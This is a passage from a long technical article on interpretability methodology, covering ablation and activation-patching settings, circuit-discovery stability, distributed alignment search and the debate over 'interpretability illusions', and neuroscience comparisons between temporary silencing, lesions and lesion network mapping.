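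Datta and colleagues weight each score by its own absolute value when averaging, so that many near-zero scores do not dilute a few strong ones. If a component restores 10% of the behaviour on nine prompts and all of it on a tenth, the ordinary average is 19% but the weighted average is 57%. The weighted average is useful for finding components that sometimes matter a lot, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much a component usually matters.

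Grouping layers has a similar effect. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored several MLP layers at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers evidently interact, so a peak "at layer 16" describes a group of layers, not that layer alone.

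A percentage also needs a baseline, which can depend on the type of ablation. In another of Miller and colleagues' tests, Pythia-2.8B had to choose which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model gave an accuracy of about a third, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. A circuit that scores 33% is therefore no better than the baseline under mean ablation, but it is above the baseline under resample ablation.

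### New samples of the same data

Changing only the sample of prompts can also change the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) measured this with several kinds of resampling. One was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some prompts repeated and others left out. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, where the index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The bootstrapped circuits were also less faithful than those from the other kinds of resampling, and circuits were less stable in larger models.

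Part of this instability comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares its new method, CEAP, with EAP-IG, a common refinement of edge attribution patching, on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's and about equally faithful. The study also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it searched each template separately. A search over mixed templates may therefore average several circuits, in proportions that vary with the sample.

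### Different inputs for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task to test whether a model that has different circuits for two kinds of input also handles them by different mechanisms. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and should predict the target next. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control set that reflected natural frequencies. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, with three fresh samples per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

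The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model, Pythia-1.4B. Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model.

The circuits for different bands nevertheless worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit's average accuracy was 0.88 on its own band and 0.86 on the others. Circuits found from different samples of the same band also differed a great deal. Only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did as well on the other samples as on its own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. In these models, the circuits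 for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule, and their accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 when they were tested on the other rule.

Each circuit still had a small advantage on its own band. To examine this, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions, added one band's own connections, and compared the accuracy gain on that band with the gain on the others. The table gives the difference between the two gains under three kinds of ablation.

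| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but under zero ablation it nearly vanished, and in two models it reversed very slightly. Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that resampling probably produced the advantage.

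The table supports that claim only weakly. Under zero ablation, the three largest models performed near chance, and the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 on any band, too little for an advantage to show. The models still worked under mean ablation. The advantage was not significant there, but in the three largest models it was larger than under resampling. When the researchers repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, they noted that a result can be significant under one ablation and not under another without the two really disagreeing.

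The paper describes the added connections as ones found in a single condition. But the gains equal the entire difference between the common core and the full circuits, so the added set probably included connections shared by two, three or four conditions, which should help several bands. The near-equal accuracy of the full circuits across bands is the better evidence for a shared mechanism, because it does not depend on which connections were added.

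The unit of ablation made a much larger difference than word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 when the researchers kept only its own connections. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core, accuracy rose by 0.85. But in the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores from the narrower test on connections, so neither unit consistently gives lower scores.

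### Different formats for one concept

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on the same concepts in different question formats. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as word and antonym, and then a new word for the model to match in the same way. The questions were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple choice with lettered options. The researchers then scrambled the examples so that they no longer illustrated the relation, replaced one head's activation with its average from unscrambled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

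Across seven relations, the top ten heads in Llama 3.1 70B changed considerably with the prompt format. Three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, while six did so only for multiple choice. Even the three shared heads wrote almost unrelated vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A head found in two experiments may therefore not do the same thing in both.

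The change of heads was only partial, however. Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another, and the five strongest heads then included one to four of the top five over all formats. Overlap was lowest for patches from open-ended into multiple-choice questions, where even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the ranking rests on very small differences. For patches from multiple choice into open-ended English, the best head raised it by as much as 0.23.

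Patching also missed the heads that represented the relation most consistently. The researchers looked for heads whose activations were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. In the 70-billion-parameter model, none of the top 20 heads by this measure was among the top 20 by patching. These heads may be inactive backups, or they may matter only in combination with other heads. Patching one head at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities.

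### When disagreement is a fault

Two patching settings can give different results because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". In one connection, the only information the program uses is each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input, so the connection does not belong. Both circuits are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the position is part of the task. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade three search methods that relied on resampling, and all three seemed to fail. Graded against the resample circuit, all three recovered it perfectly once they worked on connections.

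The same is true of many of the disagreements above. Patching from a corrupted prompt with swapped names tests how the model tells the giver from the receiver, while using unrelated names also tests how it notices that a name is repeated. To answer a multiple-choice question about antonyms, the model has to compare options and pick a letter, as well as know what an antonym is. The same heads are unlikely to do all of this.

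Disagreement between settings is a fault when they are supposed to measure the same thing. A claim to have found the IOI circuit is meant to hold beyond one particular sample of sentences, so a circuit that changes under the bootstrap is a poor estimate. Results that depend on how many prompts go into a mean have the same fault. Probability can also miss a negative head that still matters, because a probability that starts at 0.0005 has almost no room to fall.

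Noise corruption is harder to classify because its results differ from those of token replacement for two reasons. First, the two methods test different things. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" tests where the model distinguishes two landmarks, while adding noise tests what it takes to recover from an unreadable subject. Second, noise also stopped the name movers from working normally, and that part of the difference is an error for anyone interested in how the intact model works.

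If a patching result depends on a setting that the claim doesn't mention, such as the prompts or the metric, either the claim is too broad or the measurement is unstable. Repeating the experiment with the setting fixed can show which. If the results are stable under each setting, the two settings probably measure different things. Circuits found under different settings can also be run on each other's inputs, since two circuits with quite different connections can still perform the same function.

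Readers can interpret a patching result only if the researchers report their settings. A claim such as "Head 9.9 moves the name" leaves out nearly all of them. For one head, a reader needs to know both kinds of prompt, the number of pairs, the direction of patching and the metric. For a whole circuit, a reader also needs to know the replacement value and the prompts it came from, whether the researchers ablated components or connections, and at which token positions. The reader also needs the score's formula (including the order of averaging), its spread across prompts, and its value when the entire model is ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend at least three independent searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.

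## Interventions on learned directions and subspaces

Patching a whole activation copies all the information in it. For the S-inhibition heads, this includes both the name signal and the position signal. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals with specially written prompts, but such prompts are not always available. The alternative is to patch only part of the vector, either a single direction or a subspace spanned by several.

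Let a be the activation on the source prompt, b the activation on the prompt the model is now running, and v a vector of length 1. Patching along v gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

The dot product v·a measures how far a extends in the direction v. The patched activation matches a in that direction and b in every direction perpendicular to v.

The useful directions need not line up with neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two hidden units,

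h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores p. When p is 0 and q is 1, the sum is −0.34 + 0.94 = 0.60, so the answer is no. Copying in h₁ from a run where both inputs are 1 raises the sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The answer is still no, although it should now be yes if h₁ stored p. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer is yes. The network does keep p separate from q, but along a slanted direction that patching one unit at a time cannot reach.

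### How DAS finds a direction

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so researchers let an algorithm find the direction. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as "which name comes first". For each pair of prompts, the program computes the answer the network should give if one variable took its value from the source prompt. DAS then rotates the network's activations into new coordinates, replaces the chosen coordinates with their values from the source prompt, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the patched output match the program's answer as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

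The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The researcher normally chooses the number of directions, though Boundless DAS, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. The restriction to rotations matters because arbitrarily nonlinear alignments can fit almost any algorithm to a network, as Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025.

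Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural hypothesis is that the network computes separately whether each pair matches. DAS found subspaces in the first layer that matched this hypothesis with 100% accuracy. The best match using groups of neurons reached 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

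DAS rewards a direction for changing the output as predicted. It does not check whether the network uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

### A direction that works without being used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

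Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Only h₃ passes the input on to the output. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patched | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
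| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| All three | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

For the combined direction, the dot products with the two activations are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patch works because the direction combines h₁, which differs between the two runs but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which affects the output but is the same in both runs. It also sets h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never takes on any input. This case closely resembles the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

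### The MLP block in layer 8

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. The block's internal activation consists of 3,072 numbers, which a matrix turns into the 768 that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation therefore have no effect on anything later, so it contains many disconnected directions.

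They used DAS to find two directions meant to carry the position signal, one in this block and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, using names, places and a template that were not in the DAS training data. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. On average, the right and wrong names have equal logits at 100%, and the wrong name has the higher logit above 100%.

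| Patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, "connected" refers to what the name movers can read when they decide where to attend.

The table contains two of their tests. One is to patch the whole component, which slightly strengthened the right answer in the MLP block. The other is to delete the disconnected part of the direction, which should make little difference if the direction is genuine. In the MLP block, this removed most of the effect. They also found that the disconnected part clearly separated the two kinds of sentence and the connected part barely did, as in the three-unit network. Lastly, they measured the block's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention.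 This output normally hardly depended on name order, but it did so strongly after the patch.

A single direction might be too narrow to capture the MLP's representation, so they repeated the experiment with 100 directions, which removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched all 200 parts together, so that variation in one part could no longer drive the other. The effect dropped to 17%.

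Makelov and colleagues' most telling experiment used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction in its activations and added the change caused by the patch to the real block's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the direction in the real block had. Such a direction therefore seems to exist because of where the block sits in the network, regardless of what the block learned in training. They expect one in nearly every MLP block between two components that exchange a signal. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, since everything earlier components send forward at that position passes through it.

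### The case against calling it an illusion

Geiger and his four co-authors on DAS were among those who replied. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that have no effect on the next layer. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part as well. They consider this ordinary geometry that is also involved in patching single neurons.

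They support this by applying the deletion test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal. The output of the three-unit network depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ loses 80% of its effect and fails the test, so it does worse on this version of the test than the suspect direction, which loses only 60%.

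Wu and colleagues add that the true unit, h₃, would do even worse if the connected part were rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code. But rescaling restores the full output of 5 for both h₃ and the suspect direction, so both pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test cannot pick out the true unit here, because a network with a single output number has only one connected direction. An MLP block with 768 outputs can have more connected directions, so the test can be more informative there.

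Their deeper argument is that the network can be described in other coordinates. Replace h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, and the output becomes

x − x + x.

In this description, the suspect direction holds the first copy of the input, and patching it gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ replaces the last copy and gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Both directions carry x, and there is no linear-algebraic reason to prefer one set of coordinates. The objection that h₂ takes an unnatural value no longer applies either, since after the patch each new coordinate has a value that some input produces. Makelov and colleagues concede this point for the toy network.

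Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual direction, and they regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure, because several components share the position signal and a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone. Logit difference is a reasonable measure of effect, but a researcher who followed the usual practice with DAS would have discarded the MLP direction.

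In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found learned directions that did flip answers, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this result supports only the trivial hypothesis "return the source prompt's answer", and that each direction would probably fail on other facts. So neither experiment shows a suspect direction that flips most answers on new prompts. Wu and colleagues would call such a direction "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

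Much of the disagreement comes from different premises. Makelov and colleagues treat the boundaries between components as meaningful, because heads and MLP blocks tend to have different functions, and they want to know what each does on natural inputs. If two contributions inside a block always cancel, they find it more plausible that the block does nothing for the task. Wu and colleagues don't treat any set of coordinates as special. They judge a hypothesis by whether it predicts the results of interventions, and by that standard cancelling contributions are as real as any others.

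No experiment on the three-unit network could settle this, since both descriptions give the same output for every activation. But the random MLP does count against the common conclusion that a block with such a direction has learned to represent name position. If the direction appears whatever the weights are, finding it is no evidence that the block learned this.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

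Patching the residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the entire residual stream removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole that contains it.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and original activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If we approximate the output as linear between the two activations, patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and patching along a unit direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. So if patching the whole activation has an effect of 1 and patching one direction has an effect of 3, the remaining directions must have a combined effect of −2. In the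 rotated toy network, the three copies have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up exactly to the total effect of 4.

A direction that isolates a variable less cleanly can therefore have a bigger effect. Suppose the variable moves the activation by Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The variable's own direction, (1, 0), has an effect of 1, the same as intervening on the whole activation. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which the variable never changes. The perpendicular direction undoes that movement and has an effect of −0.207.

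For one pair of prompts, if θ is the angle between Δ and w, the strongest direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

In the three-unit network the factor is about 2.08, so intervening on some direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, even though the source run's output is only 5. Training that rewarded a larger output would produce that direction rather than h₃.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often patching a single learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, using 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained the directions with DAS using cross-entropy, a common loss that keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. The learned direction had a larger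 effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

In the six smallest models, they also tested earlier layers, one part of the sentence at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt, but one in ten exceeded 43%. Part of the excess effect of DAS arises because the patch changes the attention weights of later heads. Holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

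The researchers then changed only the training objective. Starting from the same random directions, they penalised the squared distance between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the prompt. At the last state, the median patch effect was within 3.0% of that target. In earlier layers, training towards the same target still produced an excess, because each site normally supplies only part of the total effect. The excess largely disappeared when they instead used the effect of patching the whole state at that site as the target.

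This shows that the objective largely determines the size of a learned effect. Training towards a given effect tends to produce it, so the result does not show that the new directions are the right ones. An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state. The average difference between two classes of activations had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

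The excess can distort comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate information in language models, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size. This lead does not necessarily mean that DAS localises information better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect in three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect as the reference.
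2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference, and attribute any excess to the choice of direction.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with later attention weights held fixed. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review, and the patch is applied to the verb "cherished" at layer 10. The DAS patch has 0.86 times the effect of replacing the prompt, compared with 0.10 for the reference. With attention fixed, the effect of the DAS patch falls to 0.09, so almost all of it depends on changes in later attention weights.

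The check measures the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it without being the one the network uses. The suspect direction in the three-unit network, for example, has a ratio of exactly 1. The check also treats the net effect of the whole state as the network's own contribution. Someone who accepts x − x + x as a real mechanism would dispute this. Tanyel and Ayvaz say the check does not settle whether such effects are illusions.

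### What a learned direction adds

Whole-activation patching can show that a layer matters to a task, while intervening on a learned subspace can show that later computation responds to one variable separately from the others. For example, in the network that compares pairs of objects, DAS could change whether the first pair counted as matching without changing whether the second did. A learned direction can also span several components. Wu and colleagues found that no single head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small had a direction that flipped the name position, but a direction across the layer's whole attention output did so in about 48% of cases. The single heads may still have moved the logits, because accuracy doesn't capture partial contributions.

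A perfect score does not establish what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 100%. But within that subspace they found a smaller one that held the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The network had stored both words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same search in the object-comparing network did no better than chance, which suggests that this network does store whether the objects match.

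A successful patch also doesn't show that the network uses the direction on ordinary prompts. The evidence that GPT-2 Small uses the residual direction came from observing the model without intervention. Makelov and colleagues measured what each head and MLP block writes along this direction, and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values depending on which name came first. The direction was also close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. The MLP direction had no such evidence, because the block hardly wrote the position signal without a patch.

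## Lesions and temporary inactivation in brains

Neuroscience's counterpart to ablation is the lesion, lasting damage to a limited area of the brain. Lesions in people usually come from a stroke, an injury or surgery, but researchers can produce them deliberately in animals.

Recordings of brain activity cannot replace evidence from lesions, because a region may be active during a task without being needed for it. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, notes that most methods for relating the brain to behaviour, including standard brain imaging, yield correlations, whereas a lesion can show that a region is necessary. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, also distinguish regions that are necessary for an ability from those only involved in it. Researchers can now also silence neurons temporarily, but Vaidya,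 Pujara and colleagues (2019), in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience*, argue that permanent lesions still provide vital data that differ from what other methods offer.

Lesions from strokes follow blood vessels and often damage several regions at once. Experimental lesions can be more precise. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes early experiments in which lesions of the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' short-term memory during distraction, and later ones that used smaller lesions to trace the effect to one part of that cortex. But even a small lesion can sever fibres of passage, the axons that run through an area on their way between other regions. Lesions of the fornix, a bundle of axons that links the hippocampus to deeper structures, were enough to cause severe memory deficits in monkeys.

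Results also depend on when the patient is tested. Soon after the damage, distant regions may work badly because they have lost their usual input, an effect called diaschisis. This makes the lesioned region seem more important than it is. Months later, the patient may have learned another way to do the task, which makes the region seem less important than it was.

### Silencing an area and destroying it

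*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary and permanent silencing of the same brain areas. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat did this with its own precise sequence of paw movements. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex that controls the paw, the rats could no longer perform the task properly.

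Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the comparison with lesions began by accident. An injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, so Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, decided to destroy the area with a toxin and see whether the effect was the same. Ten days later, without practice in between, the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

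Muscimol severely impaired all five rats that received it, even at the lowest dose. Two of them later received larger injections and then made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. In an earlier experiment, rats with permanent lesions far larger than the area the drug reached had kept the skill when first tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. In another five rats, the researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to stimulate the motor cortex for 50 milliseconds or one second after the first press. The light caused no visible movement in resting rats, but it also disrupted the task.

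Otchy and colleagues then turned to zebra finches, because the circuits behind the birds' song are much better understood. A male finch learns a courtship song when young and repeats it with little change. A brain area called HVC generates the song's timing, and a neighbouring area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input. A later paper, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, reports that HVC can produce the whole learned sequence independently of its main inputs, a process that UT Southwestern's *Birds’ songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026) compares to falling dominoes. This finding supports the view that HVC does not need Nif's input to determine what comes next in the song.

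| Manipulation | Birds | Effect on song |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol in Nif on both sides | 5 | Severely degraded when the birds sang, typically within 20 minutes |
| Muscimol 0.3 to 0.5 mm above Nif, nearer to HVC | 5 | None |
| Toxin destroys Nif on both sides | 5 | Close to normal when singing resumed two days later |
| Electric current destroys Nif on one side | 4 | Partly degraded in the first hours, reliably normal by the second day |

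After the muscimol injections, the birds sounded like juveniles that had just begun to practise, or like adults without an HVC. This suggested that HVC had stopped working normally. The injections above Nif make it unlikely that the drug had leaked into HVC.

The researchers wanted to find out what happened in HVC during the recovery, which they expected to take place within a day or two of destroying Nif. Surgery stops a finch from singing for that long, so they implanted electrodes first and destroyed Nif later by passing a current through them while the bird moved freely. They did this in 11 birds and analysed the four that lost more than 80% of Nif on the lesioned side.

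HVC's resting activity dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours (about 63% of the loss recovered in that time, if the recovery was exponential). The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average. Even when a song sounded right, HVC's activity during it differed strikingly from the pattern before the lesion. By the third day, the difference was no larger than the normal drift in such recordings. The more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less of HVC's original activity remained. Across birds, lesion size correlated at −0.91 and −0.87 with two measures of this remaining activity. This suggests that the lost input caused the change, because a side effect of the current would not necessarily have tracked the damage to Nif so closely.

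Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, and the chain slowed or stopped early. The simulated neurons then adjusted themselves until they fired at their usual rate (homeostatic regulation), and the chain ran to the end again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

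They call an area permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity in the short term but not any information from it, and instructive if the area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. By these definitions, Nif is permissive for singing a learned song, and motor cortex for the lever task. Both may be instructive for learning, since young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

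Temporary silencing can therefore make a region seem to do more than it does, because it also disrupts other regions that depend on that region's background input. The evidence for this is stronger in the finches than in the rats, since nobody recorded from the areas downstream of the rats' motor cortex. But the finch recordings followed a lesion on one side, and the inference that muscimol disrupts HVC in the same way is based on its similar effect on song.

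### What recovery leaves open

Neuroscientists usually explain the milder effects of lesions, compared with temporary silencing, by supposing that the region does contribute to the behaviour but the brain learns to manage without it. If so, temporary silencing would correctly show the region's role because it leaves no time for relearning, and the lesion would understate that role.

To address this objection, Otchy and colleagues chose tasks that they could prevent the animals from practising. The rats had no access to the task between the lesion and the test, and the finches that had lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally on their first day of singing. Both species also returned to their individual patterns of movement or song, which would be surprising if they had adopted a new strategy. The finches with electrodes sang while they recovered, so practice might have helped them, although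 their pattern of HVC activity recovered mostly overnight.

Recovery without practice still does not prove that the lost neurons had only a background role. In a later experiment, published in 2024 and described in Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again*, researchers silenced many of the neurons that carry signals from HVC, which is essential for the song, to other areas. The song broke down but recovered in about two weeks, again without practice. The remaining neurons must have reorganised without rehearsal.

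Torok and colleagues, in *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, next targeted HVC's inhibitory neurons with a virus that stops cells from signalling by making them produce part of the tetanus toxin. The song began to degrade after two to five days and soon bore no resemblance to the original. It stayed that way for weeks, then recovered, and closely matched the original by about day 70. But on day 70, neurons in HVC still fired less than in untreated birds, and neurons in RA, which HVC drives, fired more. The researchers took these measurements while the birds rested in the dark, so activity during song may have been closer to normal. Still, a behaviour can evidently recover even when the circuit has settled into a different state.

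The song also returned in three birds that had lost LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn by trial and error. Reviewers found this evidence weak because Torok and colleagues showed only examples of these birds' songs and did not measure the recovery. The reviewers also asked for proof that the virus had reached only inhibitory neurons.

### Lesion network mapping

Remote effects might also explain why lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. For example, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus. The damaged sites may all belong to one network, and in 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to find it. Researchers take the lesions of patients with the same symptom and look up each site in a connectome, here a map of which regions tend to be active together,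 based on the brain activity of healthy people rather than the patients' own. They then overlay the results and keep the regions linked to most of the lesions, often at least 75%.

More than 200 studies have used lesion network mapping, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it. In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that the method cannot distinguish one disorder from another. Their explanation, as summarised in VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), is that it repeatedly samples the same standard connectome. For example, if a region is linked to 80% of the brain, about 80 of 100 randomly placed lesions will be linked to it, which is enough to pass a 75% threshold whatever disorder the patients have. When the team tested randomly placed lesions, they got essentially the same map as for real disorders,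 according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Luca Cocchi, a member of the team, thinks the method probably cannot be fixed.

Its defenders say they knew about the overlap and already correct for it by comparing each map with maps of lesions that cause other symptoms. Fox and Shan Siddiqi reanalysed their data after the critique and concluded that the results were specific to each condition, as Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. Van den Heuvel does not think further testing can rescue maps that all come from a single connectome. Fox concedes that his group had never published clear instructions for the tests.

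In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison against chance. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the regions that scored higher with the real lesions than with the moved ones. This left some regions for visual deficits (40 lesions), amnesia (43) and stuttering (20). No regions remained for migraine (11 lesions), for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions or for 100 artificial lesions, although all three sets had shown high overlap before the correction.

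These results partly support both sides. The uncorrected method does find networks where there are none, but for some symptoms, some signal remains after comparison with a proper baseline. The visual result is a fairly easy test, though, since lesions that impair vision tend to lie in or near the visual pathway. The 11 migraine lesions may be too few to reveal a real network. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, notes that the links in a connectome are correlations, so even a specific map cannot show which region causes the symptom or whether treatment should activate or inhibit it. He proposes testing candidate regions in animals before treating patients.

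### Brains and networks as objects of intervention

| | Temporary silencing in a brain | Lesion in a brain, tested later | Ablation in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the other parts can change | They respond at once | They also adjust or relearn over time | They respond at once, with fixed weights |
| Precision | Drugs and light can spread | Damage can extend too far or cut passing fibres | Exact, if the code is right |
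| Repetition | A limited number of times | Impossible in the same area | Unlimited, on identical inputs |
| What researchers can record | A sample of neurons | A sample of neurons, or a scan | Every activation |

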